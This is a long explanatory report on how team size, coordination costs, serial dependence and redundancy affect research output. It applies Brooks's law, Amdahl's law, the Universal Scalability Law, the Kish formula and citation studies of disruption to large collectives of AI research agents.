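# Team size, coordination costs and disruptiveness in science as evidence about collectives of AI researchers

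## The question: would a thousand AI researchers do a thousand times the work?

An AI researcher collective is a large number of AI model instances that do research at the same time toward shared goals. AI companies already run early versions, with people setting the direction. These use agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps with tools such as a code editor. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organization were putting in 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026).

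Those figures measure labour, not how much research it produces. Long before anyone could ask about machines, people asked whether a human laboratory with twice the staff makes twice as many discoveries, and whether they are the same kind of discoveries.

### What a copy is

A trained language model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. Any sufficiently powerful computer can load the file and run the model, and ten thousand can do so at once. Each running instance is called a copy. All copies have the same weights, but each has its own working context, meaning the instructions, documents and results it is using for its task. Two copies that start identical begin to differ once they read different documents or get different experimental results.

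*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, points out that operators can copy a system's memory state along with its code. A copy that has spent a week learning a codebase can become a hundred copies that all know it. Human workers can't be duplicated this way, so a laboratory with a hundred new employees has to train each of them. Operators can also halt copies and resume them later. The report estimates that hardware, investment and better algorithms together raise usable computing power about tenfold a year. Ten more years of that growth would allow ten billion instances for every one that can run today. The report treats this as a hypothetical, since more advanced models may each need far more computing power.

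Running more copies is one way to add labour, and running each copy faster is another. A faster copy does more work without adding another member who needs to know what the rest are doing. "The labour of a thousand researchers" could therefore mean a thousand copies at human speed or ten copies at a hundred times that speed, and the two groups would face quite different problems. Studies of human team size provide evidence about the number of members but little about speed, because no human team has had members who think a hundred times faster than other people.

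### Why forecasts depend on the added copy

In many forecasts of AI progress, better algorithms let the same chips run more copies of an AI researcher, and those copies find still better algorithms, which allow more copies again. The strength of this loop depends partly on how much the additional copies contribute. If doubling their number doubles the pace of discovery, each round speeds up the next far more than if the newest copies mostly hinder each other.

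In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026), an economist at the research institute Epoch AI, explains why research does not scale like ordinary production. A factory with twice the labour, buildings and machines can make at least twice as many goods, because it can do the same thing twice. A second research team that repeats the first team's work adds almost nothing, since two copies of the same blueprint are worth no more than one. More researchers help only as far as someone can divide the research into different useful tasks, have them done simultaneously and combine the results. Trammell criticises standard growth models for assuming that this can go on without limit, so that every doubling of researchers speeds progress by the same proportion.

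Forecasts of progress depend heavily on how research output is assumed to scale with the number of researchers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a growth model with an exponent of 3/4 on the number of researchers, so a thousandfold increase in researchers makes progress about 178 times faster, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports much lower guesses from five AI researchers interviewed in March 2024. The interviewers asked them to imagine an AI company with 30 digital copies of each employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, which amounts to 900 times the labour. They guessed that AI progress would be 2 to 20 times faster. The sample was small and came from the interviewers' own professional networks, and the interviews took place before agents did much of the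 work inside AI companies. Still, the interviewers thought the five most representative of researchers who expect fast progress, so their guesses were not low because the interviewers had picked sceptics.

The average contribution per researcher can also mislead a company deciding whether to run more copies, because later copies may add much less than earlier ones. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* raises the possibility that a fast-growing population of AI researchers would take on the most easily divided tasks first. If so, the ten-thousandth copy would be left with work that hardly divides at all.

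### Coordination cost, serial dependence and redundancy

A large group can fall short of proportional output in three ways.

Coordination cost is the time and resources that members spend dividing work, communicating, waiting for one another and combining results, rather than on the work itself. For example, two researchers might each change the same training program in ways that work when tested alone but crash it when merged, and somebody then spends an afternoon finding out why. Checking other people's contributions before merging them is also a coordination cost. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review has become the new bottleneck at Anthropic, as one would expect when the supply of code grows faster than the supply of reviewers.

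Serial dependence means that one step must finish before the next can start, however many workers there are. If a project needs three rounds of two-week training runs, and the team must see the results of each round before designing the next, the project takes at least six weeks. A thousand researchers with enough chips could start a thousand runs on the first morning, but they would still have to wait two weeks to begin the second round. Trammell gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. Genewein and colleagues accept the same limit for digital researchers running at superhuman speed, who would still have to wait for their experiments.

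Redundancy is the part of a group's work that repeats what other members have done or would have found anyway. If two doctoral students independently test the same idea, the field learns roughly what it would have learned from one. Some repetition is useful as a check on errors, though the fifth repeat checks much less than the first. Copies of one model are prone to redundancy because they share inclinations as well as weights. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes how the company set nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on a safety research problem and gave each a slightly different starting point to keep them from pursuing near-identical ideas. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, an account of similar work, reports that independent reruns settled on the same strategies and even failed in the same ways. Trammell doubts that genius would solve this problem.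 He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

These problems are worth separating because a remedy for one can leave another unchanged or make it worse. Members who tell each other everything will seldom duplicate work, but they will spend much of their time communicating. They could save that time by never communicating, but then they might all have the same idea, and training runs would take just as long either way.

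Some tasks largely avoid all three. Anthropic can search open-source software for security flaws by giving each agent a different codebase and letting it work alone. Its security researchers also tried the same kind of work with 45 agents that had identical instructions, shared a forum and had to organize themselves across 15 projects, which gave them things to agree on.

A shortage of chips differs from serial dependence because buying more machines ends it. The interviewees in Forethought's study named the running time of experiments as the main limit on progress, which is serial dependence because researchers have to wait for a run to finish. One of them added that experiments were already queuing for computing power, which is a shortage. Researchers wait in both cases, so it is easy to confuse the two when estimating what extra researchers contribute.

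### The project, the organization and the field

People use the word "group" for things of very different sizes. A project team makes one product, such as a program, a trained model or a paper, and the members' parts have to fit together. An organization runs many projects. When one becomes crowded, managers can start another, but they then have to divide people and machines among the projects and notice when teams duplicate work. A research field contains many organizations, and most of its members never meet. They coordinate by publishing, which is slow but doesn't require meetings.

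The main bodies of evidence concern groups of different sizes. Brooks's law, a rule of thumb from software engineering, is about a single project. Studies of authorship count the names on a paper, and that team is usually much smaller than the laboratory or company its members work for. Growth models treat a whole field, an industry or the economy as one pool of researchers. There is less evidence about organizations, which fall in between, even though an AI company is one. One of Forethought's interviewees thought companies lose a good deal to poor communication, to executives who must handle all information and to departments doing work of doubtful value, and that a company of AI workers might recover some of that loss. The same person suspected that most progress comes from a few exceptional experiments that companies run despite these problems.

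Applying a result from one scale to another without an argument leads to mistakes. Thirty thousand agents at one company are not one project team but perhaps several thousand small ones, in which case a rule about overcrowded projects applies to each team and not to the total. Reasoning from a large scale to a small one can also go wrong. Economists led by Nicholas Bloom found research effort rising and research productivity falling across a range of industries, products and firms, a result that *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) cites in its account of how AI systems improve. This does not prove that extra researchers achieve little. The easy discoveries may have come first, which would have lowered productivity even in a field of constant size. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses one term for how progress responds to the number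 of researchers working at the same time and another for how it responds to the progress already made.

The largest claims about AI collectives should be judged at the scale of a whole field. Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years. They compare such a group to an entire specialized field or a large corporation, though few fields of that size would count as well-coordinated.

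### Two findings about people

In 2019 Lingfei Wu, James Evans and a co-author published an analysis in *Nature* of more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects. The study found that small teams more often produced disruptive work, which later authors cite without citing what it built on, while large teams more often developed existing ideas (summarized for general readers in the University of Chicago's *Bigger teams aren’t always better in science and tech*).

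Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, wrote in 1975 that adding people to a late software project makes it later. He argued that existing members have to train the newcomers and that each extra person increases the amount of communication the project requires.

The finding about small teams is now contested. *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (2026) argues that, for scientific papers, the advantage of small teams is largely an artifact of measurement.

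### How much, and what kind

Brooks wrote about how much work a group gets done, while Wu and Evans measured what kind of work it does. Discussions of AI collectives often conflate the two as evidence that "big groups do worse", but either claim can be true without the other.

If a person working alone publishes two papers a year and a laboratory of ten publishes twelve, the laboratory produces less per head (1.2 papers against 2), but this does not show whether its papers open new directions. Ten people with a shared instrument might publish forty papers a year, twice as many per head as the person working alone, and every one of those papers might refine a known result. Authorship records are not enough to measure output per head, because they omit the hours each author worked and the projects that never became papers.

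Research on team size distinguishes the amount and impact of a team's work from its character. In *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, the preprint of the *Nature* study, Evans (2017) begins by observing that teams dominate the production of high-impact science, then asks how the character of the work differs between large and small teams. *Maintaining the Heterogeneity in the Organization of Software Engineering Research* (2026) likewise attributes more papers and citations to large teams and more novel work to small ones.

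Which of the two matters more for AI research depends on where progress comes from. Genewein and colleagues attribute most of the past decade's gains in algorithmic efficiency to many incremental changes rather than a few breakthroughs such as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. If that continues, a collective that only developed existing ideas could still move the field quickly. One of Forethought's interviewees instead expected a new paradigm on the scale of the transformer within three to ten years, with abundant AI labour speeding up the exploratory work that leads to it. In that case, a collective that produced many refinements but no new directions would disappoint.

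### What the evidence could establish

Theories of coordination cost can be used to calculate how fast the burden grows if, say, everyone has to talk to everyone, but only observation can show whether a real group needs to work that way. Citation studies have enormous samples, and at best they could establish a reliable link between the number of authors on a paper and how later researchers use it. Causation is harder to establish because nobody assigns scientists to teams at random. Measurements of output in growing human groups could show how much output per person falls, but only for humans.

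Applying any such figure to AI copies requires an argument about where each cost comes from. Some costs arise because people forget, change jobs and need years of education, and copies may avoid those. Others come from the structure of the work and would affect any worker. This kind of argument can separate the two, but it can't establish how large the remaining costs would be.

Experiments with agent teams, in which several language-model agents divide a task or exchange messages while doing it, can change the number of workers and hold everything else fixed, which studies of people can almost never do. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger populations of agents one well-defined research problem, such as making a small language model train more efficiently, and measuring progress over a fixed period. This would show at what size additional agents mostly duplicate work or create coordination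 costs, and whether better coordination tools change that size. Field reports from AI companies cover far larger groups doing real research, but they usually lack a comparison group, and the companies choose what to publish.

Growth models come last in the chain because they turn an assumed return on additional researchers into a forecast and have to take that return from other sources. In July 2026, Trammell judged the number of researchers who can usefully work at once to be an important empirical question that has "barely been studied".

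## Theory: how coordination costs grow with group size

Fred Brooks based his conclusions about large teams on his experience managing the development of OS/360, an IBM operating system. More than 1,000 people worked on it at the project's peak, and it took about 5,000 person-years between 1963 and 1966. The system came out late, used more memory than planned and cost several times the estimate. In *The Mythical Man-Month*, Brooks (1975) traced much of the trouble to how managers thought about labour.

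Managers estimated projects in man-months, where one man-month is the work one person does in a month. The unit works well for budgets, since ten people for two months cost about as much as two people for ten. But it is a poor way to estimate schedules, because people and months are interchangeable only if the workers can divide a task among themselves and never need to talk, as when they pick cotton.

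### Brooks's argument

Brooks gave three reasons why more people do not bring a matching gain in speed.

Newcomers need time to become useful, which managers now call ramp-up time, because each one has to learn the technology, the goals, the overall strategy and the plan of work. They can't divide this learning among themselves, so the total effort rises in proportion to the number of newcomers.

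Communication can grow faster than the number of workers. If each part of a job needs separate coordination with every other part, n workers have n(n-1)/2 channels among them, one for each pair. Four workers have six channels, and a hundred have 4,950. Questions that three or four people must settle together add more communication.

Some tasks, like pregnancy, can't be divided among people, so adding people doesn't shorten them. Brooks thought debugging was largely like this, and he set aside half of a software schedule for testing and only a sixth for writing code.

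He combined these costs in a small example. Three people have four months to do 12 man-months of work, but they take two months to finish the part planned for the first month. If the manager underestimated only that part, nine man-months of work remain with two months to go. Finishing on time would take four and a half people, so the manager adds two. One of the original three spends the third month training them while the other two do two man-months of work. That leaves five people with one month to do at least seven man-months of work, so the team still misses its deadline.

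Brooks concluded that the project would finish as late as if nobody had joined, but in his figures training alone does not cause that much delay. The original three people would have finished at the end of the fifth month, while five people with seven man-months of work left would finish about halfway through it. The larger team would finish as late as the original three if it spent roughly three more man-months on dividing the work again and on longer testing. Brooks said that both would add extra work, but he did not estimate how much.

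Right after this example, Brooks introduced his law, that adding people to a late project makes it later, with the words "oversimplifying outrageously". He then made the more careful claim that the time a project needs depends on the steps that have to happen in order, while the largest number of people it can use depends on how many independent subtasks it has. A manager can therefore plan for fewer people and more months, but can't count on more people finishing in fewer months.

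### When late hiring delays a project

Critics of Brooks's law have mostly questioned how long training takes and when a project counts as late. McConnell (1999), in *Brooks' Law Repealed?*, doubted that three people could do enough in two months to need a month to explain it. He also pointed out that adding people early in a project helps, so the law can hold only near the end. Managers seldom know how near the end they are. A team that believes it is three weeks from finishing may be six months away, which gives new members plenty of time to become useful. The project still misses its planned date because the plan was wrong, but people blame the hiring. A commentary in Communications of the ACM (2019) called the law a description of bad management, while granting that Brooks had limited it to projects that were already late.

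Tarek Abdel-Hamid and Stuart Madnick studied the timing of hiring with a computer simulation of a software project, in which hiring, training and productivity affect one another over time. Adding people to a late project always raised its cost in their model, but did not always delay the finish. Newcomers slowed the team at first by taking up other people's time, and hiring them delayed the project when the work ended before they had made up for that. Adding people early was therefore much safer than adding them near the end.

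In Brooks's example, training the two newcomers takes one month of their trainer's time, and they then contribute two man-months every month. They make up for the trainer's lost month halfway through their second month on the project, provided that dividing the work again takes little effort. If the project had only five weeks left when they arrived, they would delay it.

In a related simulation, Abdel-Hamid's *A Study of Staff Turnover, Acquisition, and Assimiliation* found that the rates at which staff leave, join and settle in could raise a project's cost and duration by as much as 40 to 60 percent. The result depends on the simulation's assumptions about training and productivity, so it can't establish how often real managers hire too late.

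A team has to train each newcomer only once, but the communication its size requires takes time every week. An established group of a thousand researchers would have no training left to do and could still lose most of its time to communication.

### A worked example: half an hour for every colleague

Suppose each person in a group works 40 hours a week and spends half an hour of that time coordinating with each colleague. A group of n people then has n(40 - 0.5(n-1)) hours a week left for the work itself. Each channel between two people takes one hour in total, half an hour from each person, so this equals 40n minus the number of channels.

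If each person works 40 hours a week and each pair of people spends half an hour of it communicating, a team of ten has 45 pairs and 355 hours left for work. The time left for work peaks at 820 hours with about 40 people, each of whom spends nearly half the week communicating. A team of 80 has 3,160 pairs and only 40 hours left in total, as much as one person working alone.

The gains from adding people shrink before the average output per person looks low. In a group of 40, each person still does 20.5 hours of real work a week, but the fortieth person raised the group's weekly output by only one hour, compared with 31 hours for the tenth. A fiftieth would lower it by nine hours.

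When communication takes less time, output still peaks, but at a larger group size. If each person needs only three minutes a week per colleague, a tenth of the original time, output peaks at about 8,020 hours with 400 people and falls to 40 hours with 800. For output to peak at 30,000 members, about the number of agents at work on Anthropic's internal platform, each member could spend only 2.4 seconds a week on each of the others.

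The example holds only if everyone has to talk to everyone, whatever they are working on. Brooks made that a condition, but popular versions of his law often leave it out. The entry *Brooks's Law* in the Jargon File, a dictionary of programmers' slang, describes the gain from dividing work as proportional to the number of programmers and the cost of coordinating and merging it as proportional to the square of that number. The square comes from counting every pair, and most pairs in a large organization have nothing to discuss. The programmer Wes McKinney argues that coding agents also create a coordination problem, but in a different form, because separate sessions can produce contradictory plans that a person then has to reconcile.

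### Hierarchy, surgical teams and modules

The same eighty people have far more time for work if they are split into ten groups of eight and only the group leaders communicate across groups. Each person then spends three and a half hours a week communicating with seven groupmates, and each leader spends another four and a half with the nine other leaders. This cuts the number of channels from 3,160 to 325 and leaves 2,875 hours a week for work, about seventy times as many as before, without anyone becoming more skilled or communicating faster.

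This improvement depends on the groups needing little from one another. If each person also needed regular contact with ten people in other groups, coordination would take a further 400 hours. If the groups needed one another's results every day, the leaders would have to pass on everything their members knew, which would take each leader more than half an hour.

A single layer of leaders also has a limit. With 800 people in a hundred groups of eight, each leader would need 49.5 hours a week to communicate with the other leaders, which is more than the working week. The organization then needs leaders of leaders. If nobody at any level deals with more than a fixed number of people, the time each person spends communicating stays roughly constant as the organization grows. Seven levels of eight would cover about two million workers. But a message between distant members passes through many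 intermediaries, each of which can delay it or get it wrong.

Brooks saw organization mainly as a way to reduce the communication a project needs. He also thought that a tree of managers did not match the real pattern of communication well, which is why companies add committees and task forces that cut across it. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory of computer networks to teams of AI agents and describes a trade-off in how they are organized. A central coordinator that assigns tasks in advance reduces the number of messages and prevents conflicting changes, but one slow member can hold up everyone. Members who choose their own tasks can work around a slow colleague, but they exchange more messages and are more likely to overwrite one another's work.

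Brooks's remedy was to have fewer people make design decisions. He wanted a program to look as though one mind had designed it, and he considered this consistency more important than including every good idea. Yet a small team could not have built OS/360 in time. Brooks estimated that ten excellent programmers would have needed ten years, even if their talent made them seven times as productive and needing less communication made them seven times as productive again.

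Brooks therefore took up a proposal by Harlan Mills, a colleague at IBM, to organize programmers like a surgical team. One chief programmer, the "surgeon", designs and writes the program. A less experienced "copilot" knows all of the code and argues about the design but doesn't decide it. The other eight members support them: an administrator, an editor, two secretaries, a clerk who keeps the records, a toolsmith, a tester and an expert in the programming language. Disagreements end quickly because the surgeon has the last word.

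If two hundred people work in surgical teams of ten, each with one surgeon, the project has to coordinate twenty minds. Twenty people form 190 pairs, while two hundred form 19,900. The surgeons still need an architect who designs the whole system and leaves the details to them. Brooks had evidence from only one small test of a surgical team, which had gone very well, so his case for using many of them together rested on reasoning and on his experience of separating design from construction.

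Modularity reduces the need to communicate. Every OS/360 programmer had a workbook of all the project's documents. Within six months it was about five feet thick, and programmers had to file some 150 pages of changes on an average day. The computer scientist David Parnas held that programmers work best when they can't see inside the parts that others are writing. Each part, or module, should offer a fixed set of operations, called its interface, and hide the rest. Its builders can then change the inside without telling anyone else.

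In 1975 Brooks thought it dangerous to rely on Parnas's proposal to hide each module's internals from programmers working on other modules, because it requires complete and precise interfaces. In *The Mythical Man-Month After 20 Years*, Brooks (1995) wrote that Parnas had been right and he had been wrong. He also reported with approval that a Microsoft manager had teams of 30 to 40 people who owned their features, their schedule and their way of working. He still warned that either hiding or exposing the internals can end in disaster. When they are hidden, programmers who misunderstand a module will write faulty code around it.

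A group can benefit from dividing up its work only after someone has worked out where to divide it. Engineers building a familiar kind of program usually know what its parts will be, but researchers on a new problem may not, and working out how the problem divides can be most of the research.

### Amdahl's law: steps that have to wait

Better organization does nothing for steps that have to happen in order. The computer architect Gene Amdahl described their effect in 1967, when engineers were debating whether many processors could replace one fast one. Suppose that a job takes one worker one unit of time, and that a fraction p of it can be divided perfectly. With s workers, the divisible part takes p/s and the rest still takes 1-p. The job therefore goes faster by a factor of

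1/((1-p) + p/s).

If 95 percent of a job is divisible, ten workers finish it 6.9 times as fast as one, a hundred finish it 16.8 times as fast, and a thousand 19.6 times as fast. The speedup can't reach 20 with any number of workers, because the remaining 5 percent still takes a twentieth of the original time. If only half the job is divisible, the ceiling is 2, and ten workers already reach 1.8. Mieczkowski and colleagues note that these ceilings apply even without coordination costs, and their teams of coding agents generally fell short of them.

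The law also limits the gain from speeding up a single stage of a project. By Brooks's rule of thumb, writing code takes a sixth of the schedule. If a company made that step instantaneous and changed nothing else, the project would still take five-sixths as long, a speedup of 1.2 times.

Amdahl's formula describes a fixed job done by workers of equal speed. An AI company with more researchers could start more projects instead of finishing one sooner, and the formula sets no limit on the number of projects. Faster workers, unlike extra workers, can also shorten the part of a job that can't be divided, unless that part consists of waiting for an experiment.

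The divisible fraction can change too. A laboratory waiting for a result can start several possible follow-up experiments at once and keep whichever turns out to be relevant. Extra workers save time this way if the laboratory is willing to discard most of the follow-up work.

### The Universal Scalability Law: when more workers reduce output

Under Amdahl's law an extra worker is at worst useless. Neil Gunther, a specialist in computer performance, added a term in the 1990s that allows an extra worker to do harm. His Universal Scalability Law gives the output of N workers, as a multiple of one worker's output, as

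N/(1 + α(N-1) + βN(N-1)).

The number α measures contention, or waiting for something that only one worker can use at a time, such as a single reviewer who must approve every change. β measures the work of keeping every pair of workers consistent with each other, as when each change to a shared program forces everyone else to update their own version. If β is zero, the formula becomes Amdahl's, with α as the part of the job that can't be divided.

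With α = 0.05 and no consistency penalty (β = 0), output can therefore approach 20 times that of one worker. With β at only 0.001, output peaks near 31 workers at about 9 times one worker's output, falls to 6.3 times with 100 workers, and is slightly below one worker's output with 1,000. The peak lies at the square root of (1-α)/β, so a tenfold cut in β moves it only from 31 workers to about 97, where output is 14 times that of one worker.

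In the example with half an hour per colleague, a tenfold cut in that time moved the peak tenfold. The two calculations differ because a conversation in that example takes up only the time of the two people talking, whereas Gunther's term slows the whole group in proportion to the total number of pairs. The half-hour example better describes people who consult one another about separate tasks, and Gunther's term better describes people who keep changing the same thing.

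Engineers estimate α and β by measuring a computer system at several sizes and fitting the curve. The values above are only illustrative, and small errors in β greatly change the predictions for large groups. A β of 0.0001 would lower the output of a team of five by less than 0.2 percent, which is almost undetectable, but it would determine whether a group of a thousand was worth having. Measurements of small teams therefore poorly predict β's effect on very large ones.

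### The Kish formula: a thousand workers who count as ten

A group with no meetings or queues can still learn little if its members all think alike. Survey researchers have long had this problem, because ten interviews on one street usually reveal less about a country than ten in different towns. In 1965 the statistician Leslie Kish published a correction for it.

Suppose that N workers each estimate the same quantity, that their errors all have the same variance σ², and that the errors of any two workers have correlation ρ. The average of their estimates then has variance (σ²/N)(1 + (N-1)ρ). Fully independent workers would achieve the same variance with a smaller group, whose size is

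N/(1 + (N-1)ρ).

The effective team size depends on ρ, the correlation between workers' errors. If ρ is 0, the workers are independent and all of them count. If ρ is 1, they all make the same error and count as one. At ρ = 0.1, ten workers count as 5.3, a hundred as 9.2 and a thousand as 9.9. The effective size cannot exceed 1/ρ, which in this case is ten.

That ceiling exists only if the correlation stays the same as the group grows. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, work out what happens if it falls. If ρ shrinks in proportion to 1/N, the effective size grows in proportion to the real one. If ρ shrinks more slowly, the effective size still grows without limit, but more slowly than the real one. For example, if ρ is 0.1 in a group of a hundred and 0.01 in a group of ten thousand, the effective size rises from about 9 to about 99, an elevenfold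 gain for a hundredfold increase in workers. Even to get that gain, a manager would have to keep finding workers who differ from those already there.

Discussion can make the problem worse. Bertalanič and Fortuna model agents that see one another's answers and sometimes switch to the most common one. Each round of discussion therefore removes a fixed share of the remaining disagreement. If the correlation between agents' answers starts at 0.1 and each round removes a fifth of the disagreement, three rounds raise the correlation to about 0.54, which lowers the ceiling on effective size from ten to below two.

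Communication that takes less time, which raised output in the hours example, can therefore reduce the amount of independent evidence a group has. This effect depends on what members tell each other. They can avoid duplicating work by saying which experiments they are about to run, but if they also share what they expect to find, they may all come to expect the same result.

The formula measures independence, not accuracy. A thousand workers who all adopt a correct answer from one colleague count as one worker, even though copying did the group no harm on that question. The formula also applies only when workers judge the same thing. Chemists who each test a different compound aren't redundant in this sense, even if they all had the same training. They become redundant when they have to decide which compounds to test and all favour the same few.

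### Why headcount predicts so little

With the illustrative values used above, the formulas give very different results for groups of the same size.

| Formula and values | 10 workers | 100 workers | 1,000 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amdahl's law, 95 percent divisible | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 |
| Amdahl's law, 50 percent divisible | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Universal Scalability Law, α = 0.05, β = 0.001 | 6.5 | 6.3 | 0.95 |
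| Kish formula, ρ = 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |

The rows measure different things. Amdahl's law gives the speed of one job, Gunther's gives total output, and the Kish formula gives an amount of independent evidence. Multiplying them together would be a mistake, because a single change in how a group works can affect several of the values.

The rows differ in how far the work divides, how many people need to agree and how alike the workers' judgments are, not in headcount. A thousand people who each search a different program for errors lose almost nothing to coordination, but if they all revised one program, they could produce less than a single programmer.

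Some early figures from IBM fit this view. Joel Aron, a manager there, studied nine large software systems, each with more than 25 programmers, and Brooks reported the results. Even among these large projects, output per person differed almost sevenfold. Programmers whose work involved very few interactions wrote about 10,000 instructions a year each, those with some interactions wrote 5,000, and those with many wrote 1,500.

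Coordination may not explain the whole difference between large and small projects, because programs with many interacting parts are also harder to write. Brooks cited a study of programmers working alone in which a program half as long took less than a quarter of the time. Those programmers had no colleagues to consult, so the extra effort came from the size of the program. Attributing the whole difference to communication would therefore overestimate how much effort communication takes.

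Brooks's most expensive mistake on OS/360 came from looking at headcount before asking whether the work could be divided. The manager of a ten-person design group said it could write the system's detailed specifications well in ten months, three more than the schedule allowed. Another manager promised to meet the schedule with 150 programmers who would otherwise sit idle. Brooks gave the job to the larger group. It also took ten months and wrote worse specifications, and he estimated that the resulting inconsistencies added a year to debugging.

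## Citation studies: the finding that small teams disrupt and large teams develop

Brooks's law is about how much work a group gets done. Citation records offer evidence about what kind of work teams of different sizes do, because they show how later researchers used millions of those teams' papers.

*Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2019) examined work from 1954 to 2014: 42 million journal articles from the Web of Science citation database, 5 million US patents and 16 million software projects from GitHub, a code-sharing website. Many of these lacked the citation links needed to measure disruption, so the results on team size rest on 24.2 million articles, 2.5 million patents and only 26,900 software projects.

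Some numbers in the 2017 preprint by Evans and his co-authors changed before *Nature* published the study. For example, the number of works counted rose from more than 50 million to more than 65 million.

### The disruption index

Later researchers may cite a paper without citing the earlier work it built on, because the paper gave them a new starting point, or they may cite both. Citation counts don't distinguish between these cases. The disruption index (DI), which Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith devised for patents, compares how often each happens.

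To calculate it for one paper, called the focal paper, researchers sort later papers into three groups. N_F is the number that cite the focal paper but none of its references. N_B is the number that cite both the focal paper and its references, and N_R is the number that cite only the references. Then

DI = (N_F - N_B)/(N_F + N_B + N_R).

If 60 later papers cite only the focal paper, 20 cite it with its references and 120 cite only the references, the DI is (60 - 20)/200, or 0.20. It would be 1 if all 200 cited only the focal paper, and -1 if all 200 cited it with its references.

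Papers that cite only the references pull the score towards zero but never change its sign. If the same focal paper had also cited a famous work, so that 1,920 later papers cited only the references, its DI would be 40/2,000, or 0.02, even though the same 80 papers would still have cited it in the same way.

Most scores lie very close to zero, and about two thirds of the articles that Wu and colleagues scored fell below it. A DI of 0.20 is therefore very high. The average for 877 papers that won their authors a Nobel Prize was 0.10, which put them in the top 2 percent. Because the scores are so tightly clustered, the study mostly reports percentiles, which give a paper's rank among all papers.

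Wu and colleagues illustrate the index with two physics papers that received similar numbers of citations. One introduced self-organized criticality, the idea that a system such as a sandpile can drift by itself into a state where one more grain may set off an avalanche of any size. Most later papers that cite it do not cite its references, and its DI of 0.86 puts it in the top 1 percent. The other reported an experiment that produced a Bose-Einstein condensate, a state of matter in which extremely cold atoms behave like a single wave. Later papers almost always cite it together with Bose's and Einstein's work from the 1920s, so its DI is -0.58, in the bottom 3 percent. A low score means that a paper developed existing ideas, which can be important work. This experiment earned Wolfgang Ketterle a share of the 2001 Nobel Prize in Physics.

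Wu and colleagues also asked 20 scholars to name disruptive and developing papers in their own fields. The papers named as disruptive had an average DI of 0.21, and those named as developing averaged -0.011. But the researchers had first shown the scholars the two physics papers as examples, so the survey supports the index as a measure of the researchers' own concept of disruption. It doesn't show that other scientists would define disruption the same way.

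### What changes as teams grow

Average disruption fell with each additional team member for papers, patents and software. From teams of one to teams of fifty, it fell by 70 percentiles for papers, 30 for patents and 50 for software. The preprint described these as falls of 70, 30 and 50 percent, which is a different claim, because a paper can drop many places in the ranking while its disruption score barely changes.

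The contrast is sharpest among the most disruptive papers. If team size made no difference, 5 percent of papers at every team size would rank among the most disruptive 5 percent. Instead, 8.6 percent of solo papers did, compared with 1.4 percent of papers with ten authors. Solo papers were therefore 72 percent more likely to be highly disruptive than if team size made no difference. Wu and colleagues give the 72 percent figure right after comparing solo authors with teams of five, but it does not refer to that comparison.

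Larger teams did better on citation counts. Solo authors and teams of five were equally likely to write a paper among the 5 percent most cited, while teams of ten were 50 percent more likely to.

Small teams also drew on older and less popular work. Among solo papers, 7.2 percent ranked in the 5 percent with the oldest references, compared with 1.6 percent of papers by ten authors. Small teams' papers also took longer to gain recognition, as measured by the "Sleeping Beauty index", which is high for a paper that goes nearly unnoticed for years and then attracts a burst of citations. On average, papers by one or two authors had twice the percentile rank on this index that papers by ten authors had. The preprint had reported a fourfold difference.

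Disruptive work was risky. Developing papers were more likely to be among the most cited 1 percent within 20 years of publication, but after 30 years disruptive papers were more likely to be in that group. Disruptive papers were also more likely to be among the least cited tenth, whatever the size of the team and almost regardless of how long after publication the researchers counted citations.

*SciSciNet*, an open collection of data about research, reproduces the fall in disruption across 48.6 million publications, so a calculation error or a quirk of the Web of Science is unlikely to explain it. But the reproduction uses the same disruption index, so it can't show whether the index measures the right thing.

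The patent result depends on which citations the researchers count. US patents include citations from applicants and from the examiners who review the applications. In the preprint, disruption fell with team size when the researchers used applicants' citations but rose when they used examiners' citations. They chose applicants' citations because examiners tend to cite competing technologies rather than the ones an invention built on. That is a sensible reason, but the result is less general than the study's summary suggests.

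Other measures of originality rise with team size before they fall. Wu and colleagues measured how unusual a paper's combination of sources was, and found that this rose slowly up to about ten authors and then fell below the level of solo papers. *Creativity in scientific teams* (2014) found the same pattern for novelty, mostly because teams of different sizes covered different ranges of fields and tasks. A team of eight may therefore be better than one person at combining distant ideas, even if its papers seldom replace the work they build on.

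### Comparing authors with themselves

Small teams might be more disruptive because people who like to work alone are more original than people who join large teams. To test this, the 2017 preprint compared papers by the same author, using the publication records of 88,863 scholars. Across all scholars, each additional team member was associated with a DI 0.00027 lower. Within one scholar's own papers, the difference was 0.00018, about two thirds as large, and it was 0.00017 after also accounting for the papers' topics.

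The *Nature* article repeats the comparison with a much larger dataset of 38 million scholars and reports that most of the effect remains, but its main text does not give the two-thirds figure. A computer program matched names to people in that dataset. In a check against researchers' own publication lists, 78 percent of the papers it assigned to a person belonged to that person, so some comparisons mixed up different scholars.

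Adding ten members to a team would lower its paper's DI by about 0.0018, by the preprint's estimate. This is nearly equal to the gap between the average review article (-0.0009) and the average original paper that those reviews cite (0.0008). That gap spans 31 percentiles because so many papers score close to zero. A very small difference in how later papers cite a work can therefore lower its rank a lot.

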